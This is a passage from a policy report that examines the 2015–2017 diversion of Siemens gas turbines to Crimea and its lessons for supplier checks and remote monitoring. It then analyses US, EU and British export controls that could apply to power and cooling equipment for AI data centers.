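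## The Siemens gas turbines moved to Crimea

A supplier can record the correct delivery address and still lose track of its equipment if the buyer later moves it. In the best-documented example, a Siemens joint venture in Russia sold four large gas turbines for a power station on Russian territory. The turbines ended up in Crimea, although Siemens had a written promise that they wouldn't. European Union sanctions barred European companies from supplying energy equipment there.

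### From the contract to the port of Sevastopol

Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014. The peninsula had relied on mainland Ukraine for about 80 percent of its energy, so in August the Russian government decided to build two gas-fired plants at Sevastopol and Simferopol. The EU banned the supply of energy equipment to Crimea that summer. Russia had no good substitute for foreign turbines. According to Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news outlet that accuses Siemens of complicity, Russian factories made no gas turbine larger than 32 MW.

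Technopromexport, a subsidiary of the Russian state conglomerate Rostec, took on both Crimean plants. In March 2015 it bought four turbines from Siemens Gas Turbine Technologies, a joint venture in St. Petersburg. Siemens owned 65 percent of the venture and the Russian firm Power Machines owned the rest, according to Reuters' *Siemens turbines delivered to Crimea despite sanctions*. The stated destination was a new plant at Taman, in southern Russia, about 16 km from Crimea. Sanctions on Crimea did not cover Taman, so the sale was lawful as described.

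The joint venture sold the turbines on condition that the buyer would not ship them to Crimea or send power from them there, according to media reports cited in the law firm Akin Gump's *Russia Sanctions* (2017). This kind of promise, called an end-use clause, gives the seller a contractual claim if the buyer breaks it, but no way to detect the breach.

Most of the dates below come from Euromaidan Press.

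| Date | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Technopromexport says it wants to build the Crimean plants | Yes |
| September 2014 | The EU sanctions Rostec's head, Sergei Chemezov, over those plans | Yes |
| March 10, 2015 | Technopromexport buys four turbines, officially for Taman | Not until June |
| June 30, 2015 | The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports that the turbines are really for Crimea | Yes |
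| October 16, 2015 | Technopromexport resells the turbines to a sister company with almost the same name | Apparently not |
| November 2015 to January 2016 | The turbines leave Hamburg for St. Petersburg, according to prosecutors | Apparently not |
| August 2016 | Reuters reports that the Crimean project has settled on Siemens turbines | Yes |
| November 2016 | Technopromexport complains that Siemens is holding back parts | Yes |
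| June 29 to July 8, 2017 | Ships bring the turbines to Sevastopol and Feodosiya, in Crimea | Yes, from photographs and press reports |

Reuters says the joint venture made the turbines at its St. Petersburg factory, while German prosecutors say they came through Hamburg, so the Hamburg cargo may have been the main components. The reported price ranges from about €112 million in the prosecutors' case to €213 million in Euromaidan Press. Siemens says it delivered all four turbines in the summer of 2016, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in November 2016 that only two had reached Taman.

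### The warning signs

The clearest warning sign was the buyer, Technopromexport, which had been publicly linked to both Crimean plants for about seven months by the time of the contract. The EU had sanctioned the head of Technopromexport's parent company over the plans for those plants. Other Russian energy companies had refused to move generating units to Crimea because they feared sanctions.

The Taman plant, by contrast, hardly existed. Euromaidan Press found that the Russian government's August 2014 decision provided for a plant there but gave it no budget. The outlet's later article *Siemens fails to convince Russian court that it was duped in Crimea* reported that no Taman plant appeared in Russia's energy plans at all. Either way, the project had no investor when Technopromexport bought the turbines. By the summer of 2016, it was known that the government's later tender for the plant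 had attracted no bidders, according to the human rights writer Halya Coynash in *The True Cost of Siemens Collaboration in Violating Crimea Sanctions*.

Critics also cite the size of the order, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the order also roughly matched the plan for Taman. The joint venture sold only the four gas turbines, which make about 160 MW each, or 640 MW in total, close to the 660 MW planned for Taman. If the exhaust heat from each gas turbine also drives a steam turbine, each set makes about 235 MW, and the four together produce 940 MW, exactly what the two Crimean plants needed.

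The mismatch became visible in August 2015, when the sister company sought four steam turbines, also supposedly for Taman. Power Machines, which built them, was one of the seller's two owners, with 35 percent of the joint venture, so it could have seen the mismatch.

Anyone who looked up the sister company would also have found that about 91 percent of its 730 tenders were for the Crimean plants. A Russian automation institute won a contract to supply control systems for the turbines at "Taman", then wrote in its annual report that it would deliver the systems to Crimea. But the joint venture's contract was with the original company, so Siemens would have had little reason to look up the sister company unless it already knew about the resale.

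### Siemens' account and the critics' account

Siemens said its customer deceived it. Fox Business' *Siemens Cuts Russia Presence After Turbines End Up in Crimea* reports that the company repeatedly asked Technopromexport for assurances that it would install the turbines at Taman. In 2016 and again in March 2017, Siemens said it had "no reason" to expect a diversion. *Siemens Reduces Russian Presence After Turbines Go to Occupied Crimea* (Dauer, 2017) reports that after an internal review, Siemens said it had found no sign that anyone had broken export-control rules.

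Coynash and Euromaidan Press think a company with Siemens' knowledge of Russia could not have believed the Taman story. Euromaidan Press also suggests that Siemens sold the turbines as a political favor, perhaps in return for profits from the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline. It offers no direct evidence of such a deal, but points out that the purchase was strange and that the contract bypassed Russia's public tender system.

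Siemens' conduct in late 2016 counts against deliberate collusion. DW reported that Technopromexport publicly accused Siemens of delaying parts for the turbines, and Kommersant reported that Siemens had put two turbines on hold and offered to check where the others were. Euromaidan Press explains this as a change of tactics, which is possible. Coynash makes a better objection to the location check, which is that if Siemens did visit, it would have found the turbines at Taman but also seen that nobody was building a power station around them.

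The charge of carelessness is much easier to support. Siemens had a promise from a buyer with an obvious motive to break it, and for about two years answered press reports by repeating that promise. The critics are also right that the contract gave Siemens no practical way to stop the move.

### Failed lawsuits and an acquittal

After denying that it had delivered turbines to Crimea, Siemens announced on July 21, 2017 that all four turbines were there. It said they had been "locally modified" and illegally moved. The company renewed an offer to buy them back and cancel the contract, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Siemens says all four 'Taman' turbines illegally shipped to Crimea*. A week later, Technopromexport claimed that it had offered to sell them back in 2016 and that Siemens had refused. If so, Siemens missed the simplest way to prevent the diversion, but there is little independent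 evidence for either company's account.

Siemens and the joint venture had already sued both Technopromexport companies in Moscow, asking the court to seize the turbines, cancel the contract and order their return. The court refused to seize the turbines, and on December 14 it dismissed the case, finding no proof that the buyer had misled the seller when they signed the contract. It also rejected Technopromexport's argument that a ban on use in Crimea violated Russian sovereignty, so the end-use clause survived, but the suit did not get the turbines back.

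The October 2015 resale had weakened the clause further, because the contract between the two sister companies left out the Crimea restrictions. Siemens called the resale a sham but lost on that point too. Another suit by the joint venture failed in January 2018, and an appeal court upheld the result, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Court confirms dismissal of Siemens lawsuit in Crimean turbines case*. Technopromexport also argued that it had upgraded the machines so much that EU sanctions no longer applied (Meduza, *A Moscow court says Russia doesn't have to give back the four*, 2017).

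A better clause would require the buyer to impose the same terms on anyone who later acquires the equipment, and would send disputes to arbitration outside the buyer's country. It could also give the seller a right to inspect. These changes would help more against a private developer of an AI data center than against a state company backed by its own government, but they would protect the public only if the seller chose to enforce them.

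The EU responded on August 4, 2017 by sanctioning the two Technopromexport companies, their director, two Russian energy officials and Interautomatika, which supplied power plant controls. Siemens owned about 46 percent of Interautomatika and had announced two weeks earlier that it would sell its stake. Siemens also stopped delivering power equipment to state-controlled customers in Russia, as reported in Reuters' *Siemens retreats from Russian energy after Crimean scandal*.

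German prosecutors took much longer. Prosecutors in Hamburg began investigating three Siemens employees based in Russia in 2018 and had five suspects by December 2021, according to two notes by the law firm Duane Morris, both titled *Germany*. In March 2024 they charged all five with knowingly helping to export the turbines to Crimea (Reuters' *Germany charges five with helping illegal turbine sales to Crimea* (2024)). A year later a court sent two of them to trial and dropped the case against the other three, a decision that prosecutors appealed (Brussels Signal's *German court puts ex-Siemens executives on trial for alleged Russian sanctions-busting* (2025)). The outcome of the appeal does not seem to be public.

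The trial of the two men, a managing director and a head of sales, began in July 2025 (junge Welt's *Turbinenlieferung auf Krim*). Prosecutors asked for suspended sentences of eleven and seven months. In January 2026 the court acquitted both because it was not convinced that they had broken the embargo intentionally, according to dpa's *Freispruch in Prozess um Turbinen-Lieferung auf die Krim* (2026). The verdict was not final at the time, and there seem to be no later reports of an appeal.

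The acquittal doesn't show whether Siemens checked its buyer properly, because the court was deciding whether two people had acted intentionally. Under a know-your-customer duty, as under the pill-press rule, a regulator could penalize a supplier for skipping a check, whatever its sales manager believed. The regulator could also act much sooner than the criminal court, which gave its verdict about eight and a half years after the turbines reached Crimea.

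### What each duty would have changed

No official had to approve the sale in 2015, because the sanctions covered Crimea and the declared destination was in Russia. The table assumes that each duty was in force in Germany and applied to the Russian joint venture, though a German law might not have applied to it.

| Duty | What it would have added | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Order report | The buyer, the model and "Taman", in March 2015 | An early official record with a false destination |
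| End-user check | The buyer's role in Crimea and the sanctions on its parent's head | A reason to refuse, if the rule required refusal |
| Plausibility check against power plans | A plant with no budget or investor | A reason to hold the turbines before they left Hamburg |
| Inspection after delivery | Turbines in storage with no plant under construction | A warning, but no power to stop the ship |

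An order report would have been useful only if an official compared it with other information, which the German government had. The magazine WirtschaftsWoche reported that in September 2016 Putin assured Sigmar Gabriel, whom Euromaidan Press describes as foreign minister, that the turbines would not go to Crimea. By then the turbines had left Germany. An official who received a report in March 2015 would have had about eight months before the first shipment from Hamburg.

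The buyer did not hide its identity, so it would have passed an end-user check that only confirmed its name and ownership. A better check would have covered whether the buyer had a forbidden project that needed the same equipment. Similarly, a supplier with an order for smelter transformers would check whether the customer also builds AI data centers. A large developer may do both, so a yes should lead to more questions, not automatic refusal.

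The plausibility check looks like the most useful of the four because it doesn't depend on the buyer's honesty. The joint venture could have asked who was paying for the Taman plant, who would build it, and when the gas and grid connections would be ready. It could have asked again before shipping and required the buyer to disclose any resale.

The same questions would be harder to apply in today's turbine market. GE Vernova's customers often reserve turbines before choosing a site, and Chevron ordered seven well before it had a contract with Microsoft. A seller that refused every order without a finished plan would turn away many honest customers. It would make more sense for sellers to accept a vague answer at the reservation and require a confirmed site, contractor and grid or gas connection before shipment. For an order of transformers, an official could ask the utility whether the supposed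 smelter had applied for 100 MW at that address.

An inspection after delivery would not have recovered the turbines unless the inspector had the power to hold them. Two of them apparently sat at Taman from at least November 2016 to June 2017, so an inspector could have noticed the empty site months before the move. A location tracker would have reported the journey, but the crossing was only 16 km and the Russian state supported it.

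An inspection would work better for a domestic AI site. The developer can't use the transformers until it connects them, and they then have to stay in place for as long as the site runs. An inspector who visits a site declared as a smelter a year after delivery will find the transformers either missing or connected to a building. The inspector would still need to look inside, because the outside might not show whether the building held chips.

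Siemens tightened its controls after the diversion. DW's *Siemens sells Russia firm over turbine scandal* (2017) reported that new gas power projects in Russia would go only through companies Siemens controlled, with Siemens staff overseeing delivery and installation. In December 2017 Siemens agreed to build a 495 MW plant in the Russian republic of Tatarstan on those terms. This is a much stronger safeguard than a buyer's written promise, because the seller hands over a working plant instead of crated equipment. But it costs more, and a manufacturer has little reason to insist on it if competitors don't.

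### What a maker sees after delivery

The maker of a gas turbine usually stays involved with it for longer than makers of most other industrial equipment do. The blades just behind the burners wear out because, even with protective coatings and cooling air, they run in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Operators of large turbines typically open the machine to inspect or replace these parts after roughly 25,000 to 33,000 hours, or about three to four years of continuous running. Each major inspection requires expensive spare parts and specialist engineers.

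Many owners buy this work through a long-term service agreement, under which the maker supplies parts and crews for ten years or more. The owner pays partly based on the turbine's running hours and number of starts, so the maker needs accurate operating records. These agreements can be worth as much as the sale, and prosecutors in Hamburg alleged that the accused hoped to profit from one on the Crimean turbines as well as from selling them (TRT Global's *Немцы тайно поставили турбины в Крым*). That future income gives a maker a reason not to ask its customer awkward questions.

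Remote monitoring often comes with the agreement. GE Vernova has publicly described how its monitoring center in Atlanta works:

1. Sensors on the turbine measure temperatures, pressures, vibration, speed and power output.
2. A computer at the plant collects the readings, as often as every second.
3. The computer sends data to the center over a protected connection.
4. Software compares the readings with normal behavior, and engineers on duty around the clock warn the plant if something looks wrong.

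The data go to the maker and the plant operator, and no public authority normally receives them. How much the maker gets and how soon depends on the contract and the plant's security rules.

Remote monitoring would have been of little use at Taman. The monitoring link normally starts when engineers commission a turbine, and nobody commissioned these turbines before they left for Crimea. Equipment in storage sends no data unless it carries a separate tracker. Even if the link had been running, the weather readings would barely have changed over such a short distance, so the maker would have needed the network address or a location signal to detect the move.

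Owners of other equipment depend less on the maker. A large transformer can run for years with routine oil tests, and an independent company can do most of the maintenance. Makers sell sensors for oil temperature, dissolved gas and load, but utilities often keep the readings on their own systems. Backup generators may transmit their location and condition, but they rarely run, so their data gives almost no information about the site's normal power use. A rule based on service records would therefore work best for on-site gas turbines, which only some AI data centers have.

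### Running turbines without the maker

Siemens would not say in July 2017 whether it would help start or service the turbines, citing client confidentiality. If suppliers had to report to a regulator, they could at least no longer give that reason for withholding such information from officials. Reuters reported at the time that Russia would struggle to switch the turbines on, according to UNIAN's *Siemens renews offer to buy back turbines from Russia, annul contract*. Rostec had earlier tried to get similar turbines from an Iranian company with a Siemens license, but they could not agree on technical and commercial terms.

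Interautomatika, a Russian company in which Siemens was still the largest shareholder, helped Technopromexport install and commission the turbines, according to CGTN's *Siemens withdraws from Russia joint venture after turbines turn up in Crimea*. Technopromexport owned 17 percent of Interautomatika and had already hired it for the control systems at Taman. So even if a supplier refuses to start up a diverted machine, a firm it partly owns may do the work.

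Meduza reported in December 2017 that two of the four turbines were in service. That may have meant test runs, since Putin did not open the finished plants until March 2019. Siemens' refusal to help may have contributed to the delay, but construction was also behind schedule, so the size of its effect is unclear. There is little public evidence of who has maintained the turbines since, or where the spare parts come from.

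Western makers withdrew from Russia on a larger scale after the full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. TRT Global says the turbine joint venture passed to Siemens Energy in 2020 and that the company sold it in late 2022. The venture had opened a plant near St. Petersburg in 2015 to assemble and service turbines. The plant probably stayed in use under its new owner, so Russia did not lose all its turbine expertise when Siemens Energy left.

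Reliable figures on how Western-built turbines have performed in Russia since 2022 are hard to find, because operators have good reasons to hide breakdowns and makers that have left can't inspect the machines. In an early example, in the summer of 2022, the Russian gas company Gazprom cut deliveries to Germany through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline. It blamed the delayed return of a Siemens Energy turbine from repair in Canada, which the German government called a pretext. Gazprom later stopped the flow completely, citing an oil leak in another turbine. Siemens Energy replied that engineers can normally seal such a leak on site, but nobody outside Gazprom could check.

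A dispute over trains better shows what happens when a maker ends its service. Siemens's rail business, Siemens Mobility, stopped work under a contract with Russian Railways on May 13, 2022, and the railway continued the maintenance itself. In September 2026 a Moscow court upheld an award of just over €1.5 million against Siemens Mobility, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Суд оставил в силе решение о взыскании с Siemens 1,5 млн евро* (2026). A railway can do more of its own repairs than a turbine owner can, because few factories make the blades for a turbine's hottest section. Still, an owner with a decent workshop can probably keep a turbine running for years after the maker leaves, especially if it runs the machine gently or buys parts through intermediaries.

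### Remote monitoring as a check on AI sites

Suppose the 100 MW data center has its own gas turbines, and the law lets a regulator see the turbine maker's monitoring data. The regulator would learn when the site first drew power, how quickly the load grew and whether it ran day and night. An order report provides much less, since it cannot show whether the site ever opened.

The data would also put an upper bound on how much computing the site could have done. At the rates used earlier for training times, 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about four months to reach 10^27 FLOP. If the turbines had run at full load for only two months, the site could have done at most about half that much computing, assuming the regulator knew which chips the site had. The same log would be almost useless for checking a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, because the site would pass either within about a day.

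The regulator still couldn't tell what the computers were doing, because a site running finished models for millions of users may draw as much power as one training a new model. Training often makes the load swing sharply, which might be a clue, but operators can smooth the swings with batteries or by giving idle chips meaningless work. Some owners would do this simply because sudden swings strain the turbines.

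A more basic weakness is that the owner can disconnect the link. The turbine will normally keep running, and the owner can hire an independent service company or send the maker only summaries of running hours. Requiring the maker to report lost connections would help, because a site that lost its connection soon after start-up would deserve a visit. But plants also lose connections during upgrades, when contracts change hands, and when security staff bar outsiders from the controls. The US grid-security orders treat remote access as a risk for the same reason. A one-way link, which sends readings out but cannot carry commands in, would reduce that risk.

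An owner planning to hide a site would probably refuse monitoring. If the law made monitoring a condition of sale, the buyer could choose second-hand turbines or connect to the grid instead. Monitoring is better suited to checking sites that their owners have declared. For example, an operator that had agreed to keep its data center below a certain power level could use the turbine maker's records to support its claim that it had done so.

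For undeclared sites, makers should probably report the commissioning date and the address where their engineers did the work, as these would be the most useful details. A buyer can give a false address on an order form but can't easily hide the site's location from the engineers who work there. The duty would also have to cover independent installers, because the Crimean buyer had an installer ready when Siemens would not help.

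## US end-use controls on supercomputers and AI data centers

The Siemens sale was lawful in 2015 because the sanctions depended on the declared destination. A catch-all export control depends on what the seller knows about the actual use, so it can require a license for goods that are on no control list. The United States has two such controls on large-scale computing. One covers supercomputers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The other, in force since November 19, 2026, covers foreign data centers that supply computing power to companies from those countries. Neither requires a license for an ordinary transformer or chiller unless the government takes a further step.

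### How a catch-all works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to nearly all commercial goods made in the United States or shipped from it. They are administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that ran the transformer survey. Most of these goods, including ordinary transformers and chillers, can go to most countries without a license. A catch-all rule requires a license if the item falls within the rule's scope, the use or user is forbidden, and the exporter knows about that use or user.

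The regulations define knowledge broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Sellers therefore don't protect themselves by avoiding questions that might have awkward answers. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* notes that BIS has told chip exporters to avoid "self-blinding". If a warning sign appears, the seller has to resolve it before shipping or apply for a license.

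BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) lists warning signs for chip sellers. According to Reed Smith, they include a sudden jump in orders and a residential address. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* also mentions a buyer who gives no installation address and a data center that can't confirm it has the necessary infrastructure. In practice, infrastructure mostly means power, cooling and space. A chip seller could check this by asking for the delivery papers for the site's transformers and chillers.

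The exporter's knowledge is judged at the time of export, not when it signed the contract, which matters for equipment that takes years to build. Under this test, Siemens' joint venture could not have relied on the buyer's promise about Taman once press reports contradicted it months before the first shipment.

The government can also give companies the relevant knowledge by publishing it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that in 2025 BIS published its view that certain Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend line, had probably been made in breach of US rules. After that, no company could easily claim ignorance. A regulator could likewise publish the address of a suspected undeclared data center. This would put every equipment maker on notice, but it would also alert the site's owner and might harm an innocent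 owner.

BIS can also act more discreetly by sending a letter to one exporter, telling it that a specific sale needs a license because the risk of a forbidden use is too high. The requirement then applies whatever the company believes. If an official gives the notice orally, a signed version must follow within two working days. Companies that receive no letter must still apply the knowledge test themselves.

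### A transformer for a Chinese supercomputer

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the supercomputer control that October, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised it a year later. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion double-precision operations per second, or 200 quadrillion at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 400 racks). About 3,000 H100s, drawing only 3 to 4 MW, would meet this threshold, so most large AI data centers in China count as supercomputers.

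The rule is section 744.23 of the regulations, BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. In the version last updated in February 2025, the forbidden activities include the "operation, installation (including on-site installation), maintenance (checking), repair" of a supercomputer, which could easily cover supplying its power and cooling. But the paragraph applies only to chips, computers, electronic assemblies and components with particular product codes. Ordinary transformers and chillers have none of those codes, so a US maker could know for certain that its transformer was for a Chinese supercomputer and still need no license under this paragraph.

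The next paragraph of the rule, on factories that make advanced chips, is much broader and covers "any items subject to the EAR" if the exporter knows that they will be used to develop or produce chips at such a plant. A chiller that cools the production tools probably qualifies. A transformer that feeds the whole building is less certain, since someone could argue that it supplies the plant and not the production. BIS evidently could write a rule covering ordinary goods, but it limited the supercomputer paragraph to computing hardware.

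The table applies these rules, and two others that cover unlisted goods, to a transformer or chiller made in the United States.

| Situation | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows the equipment is for a commercial AI data center in China | No | The supercomputer paragraph covers only listed computing hardware |
| BIS has sent the seller a letter about this customer | Yes | Letters under section 744.23 can cover any item subject to the EAR |
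| The buyer is on the Entity List, a list of restricted foreign organizations | Usually | For many buyers, including several Chinese national supercomputing centers, the list covers every item subject to the EAR |
| The seller knows the site serves Chinese military intelligence | Yes | A separate catch-all covers any item subject to the EAR |
| The equipment is for a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips | Probably for a chiller, less clearly for a transformer | The chip-plant paragraph covers any item used in production |

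All five answers assume that the equipment is subject to the EAR. A transformer made in South Korea or Germany usually isn't. It can be if American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, but only parts that would need a license for the destination country count toward that share. The steel, bushings and pumps in a transformer normally wouldn't need a license for China, so the share would be close to zero. The calculation also excludes end-use rules, so a forbidden end use doesn't make ordinary American parts count toward the 25 percent.

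The other route is the foreign direct product rule, which makes goods produced abroad with certain American technology or software subject to the EAR. The supercomputer version depends on technology from the electronics, computing and telecommunications parts of the control list. It suits chips, most of which depend on American design software or factory tools, but is poorly suited to a transformer's wound steel core. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the approach, again for chipmaking.

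Controls on people can apply where controls on equipment do not. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* describes May 2025 guidance that applies license requirements to Americans who provide "support" for AI training on behalf of Chinese parties. The underlying powers cover weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, and Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* describes BIS's warnings in those terms. An American engineer who commissioned a Japanese turbine at a data center known to train models for Chinese military intelligence would probably need a license, even though the turbine did not. Makers often send specialists to commission large turbines, so controls on people could be more useful than a rule about the hardware.

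There seems to be no public enforcement case over a transformer or chiller sold to a supercomputer site. The best-known penalties for goods other than chips involve sales to organizations on the Entity List. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to Huawei. In 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software and hardware, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that had worked on supercomputers. Some of Cadence's employees in China knew that the customer's name was an alias. In both cases the authorities could start by showing that the buyer was a named organization, which is easier than proving a forbidden use.

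### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent time on them in other countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not an export. BIS (2026) says its new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip controls.

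The new section 744.24 requires a license to send advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The section does not apply to chips installed in the United States.

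The limit is an aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 at 8 bits and almost the same at 16, so the measure avoids the uncertainty about precision in the 2023 order on AI clusters.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s would exceed the limit. Either group would draw less than 1 MW. If the 100 MW site were in Malaysia, Chinese companies could trigger the license requirement by renting less than 1 percent of its computing.

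Splitting the work among several sites doesn't necessarily avoid the controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources and workloads over a network. It suggests that operators consider separating the computing they sell to restricted customers. Twenty hidden sites that trained one model together would count as one, but they might not if they ran unrelated jobs.

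A chip seller must obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data center refuses or can't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller first resolves the doubt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the inquiry also covers customers in unrestricted countries who train or supply models for Chinese companies.

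The duties continue after delivery. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a data center that later starts serving restricted customers above the limit needs a license for that change, even if it had no part in the original import. The exporter must warn the recipient of this in advance. Data centers that already provided such service have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. No license is needed for computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if someone files a report about it.

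The rule also requires a license to send the same chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. The exporter needs no license if the recipient has American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, but must then file monthly reports with BIS. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that each report is due by the first business day of the month after the transaction. The reports identify the parties, their ultimate parents and the destination.

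These monthly reports are the closest existing equivalent to a supplier reporting duty for AI sites, but they come late because chips are among the last things a data center receives. An equivalent report on high-voltage transformers could arrive a year or more earlier, though it couldn't identify the computing.

### Extending the test to power and cooling equipment

BIS could try to apply the data center test to transformers, turbines and chillers, but it would have to replace most of its parts.

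| Part of the test | For chips and servers | For power and cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Goods covered | Existing product codes | New codes, or any item above a stated rating |
| Limit | 12 million TPP | Megawatts, because the maker doesn't know which chips the site will hold |
| Split sites | Add up networked sites | Add up orders by buyer or address, because the maker can't see the network |
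| When the seller must know | Usually shortly before the chips start work | Perhaps two years before the site has customers |
| Who answers the questions | The data center | Often a contractor or utility |

The first difficulty would be setting the power threshold. A 1 MW threshold would match the chip rule but also cover offices and hospitals. In its 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 MW, and that would be a more sensible starting point. But a site just below 10 MW could still provide about ten times the computing power that triggers the chip rule, so this threshold would miss some sites that the chip rule covers.

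The presumption of knowledge causes a worse problem. A chip seller usually deals with the data center operator, who knows its customers or can identify them. A transformer maker may sell to a utility whose largest customer has not yet signed a lease. If the buyer's silence counted as knowledge, the maker would need a license for an ordinary grid order. The rule could instead require the buyer to declare whether the equipment will mainly serve a data center, and require the operator's customer information only when the answer is yes. The seller would ask again before shipment, because its knowledge at that point is what matters legally.

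The limits of US jurisdiction would narrow the rule further. A developer building in Malaysia could buy transformers from Korean, Japanese or Chinese factories that use no American technology. The rule would cover American-made turbines, generators and chillers, and large turbines offer the most leverage because so few companies make them.

The extension would mostly duplicate the chip rule at sites that use American chips, while relying on less information. It could add something where the chips are Chinese or smuggled, since no honest chip seller is there to ask questions, but buyers of those chips are also the most likely to choose Chinese transformers. A letter to one turbine maker about one suspicious site would be less burdensome than a general rule and might achieve as much. Section 744.23 allows such a letter for any item, but only for that section's own end uses. WilmerHale's *US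 Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes letters under the new section as covering "specified" items, which could mean the listed hardware or any item named in the letter.

Export controls on transformers would have a stronger legal basis than the chip rule in one respect, because a transformer physically crosses a border and its export falls within ordinary export law. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority over a foreign company that merely provides access to computers, since BIS itself had supported a bill to give it that power and Congress had not passed it.

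### The European and British catch-alls

European Union catch-all controls are narrower. Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) applies to unlisted goods that may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can carry them. It also covers military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods exported without permission. The exporter needs a license if the national authority has informed it of such a use. An exporter that is aware of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a license. Member states may extend the duty to exporters that have grounds for suspicion.

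An ordinary AI data center fits none of these purposes, however powerful the models it trains. One built for a foreign army might, but it is unclear whether the EU's arms embargo on China, which rests on a 1989 political declaration, counts under the regulation. A separate EU catch-all covers surveillance technology that could be used for repression, but it is unlikely to cover an electrical transformer.

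Britain has kept similar controls since leaving the EU and in 2022 added China to the countries covered by its military end-use control. The British government can also inform an exporter that unlisted goods are for a restricted country's armed forces, police or intelligence services. Such a notice could stop a British-made generator from going to a Chinese military data center, but it would be much harder to justify for a commercial AI company's data center. Export controls would not affect an undeclared site in Britain.

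To cover AI sites directly, either system would need a new end use, such as "a data center above 10 MW that is not on the international register". The EU regulation lets a member state control unlisted dual-use goods for public security reasons, so one government could act before the others. Exporters could then face different rules for the same transformer in neighboring countries.

### Uncertainty and lost sales

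The American chip industry has objected to BIS's controls for years. In its comments on an earlier worldwide licensing plan, the Semiconductor Industry Association criticized the plan's complexity and called parts of it impractical (SIA, 2025). BIS stopped enforcing that plan a month later and has now formally withdrawn it.

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the replacement rule doesn't explain how BIS will judge applications, or what happens to a data center that applies in time but gets no license. Katten found an apparent contradiction in the rule, which exempts recommendation systems although its preamble allows them to continue for only 90 days. BIS also claims that section 744.23 has always covered data centers whose main remote user is Chinese, though Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. BIS invites companies that read the section differently to report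 themselves.

BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and could fix some of these defects. It can also answer individual questions through advisory opinions. The presumption of knowledge makes it fairly clear that sellers must get either the customer information or a license before shipping. That would be little help to a transformer maker if the customer information didn't exist yet. A fair rule would have to say what the maker should do in that case, and protect a maker that had asked the required questions and kept the answers.

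Long contracts make the uncertainty more expensive. If BIS refused a license just before shipment, a transformer maker could be left with a large unit that fits no other site, whereas a chip seller could sell the chips to someone else. The existing review standards for section 744.23 include "contract sanctity", so BIS could take an old contract into account, but it need not approve the sale. It would be better for BIS to decide on the license before manufacture, then check before shipment whether anything had changed.

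The other objection is that customers will buy elsewhere. SIA (2024) says that overseas markets account for more than 80 percent of US chip sales and argues that this income pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. The reply for chips is that the United States and its allies still control most of the best technology, so a refused buyer gets something worse. This reply doesn't work for transformers, because China makes more of them than any other country and a Chinese unit would power an AI data center perfectly well. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018's statement of policy, Congress accepted that controls by one country on widely available goods are generally less effective.

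However, equipment makers would lose less than they might fear in the next few years, because another customer would often take a refused buyer's place in the queue. They would lose sales later if foreign utilities concluded that American suppliers were unreliable and approved Chinese ones instead. That is less likely for large turbines, although Chinese manufacturers are trying to enter that market too.

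A duty to report exports would cause less of this damage than a license requirement, because the sale goes ahead. If BIS wanted to extend the November rule to electrical equipment, it would do better to start with the monthly reports, limited to American-made units for foreign data centers above 10 MW. The reports would show how often makers know the final customer before shipment, which any stricter test would depend on.

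## Trade restrictions on ordinary industrial equipment sold to Russia

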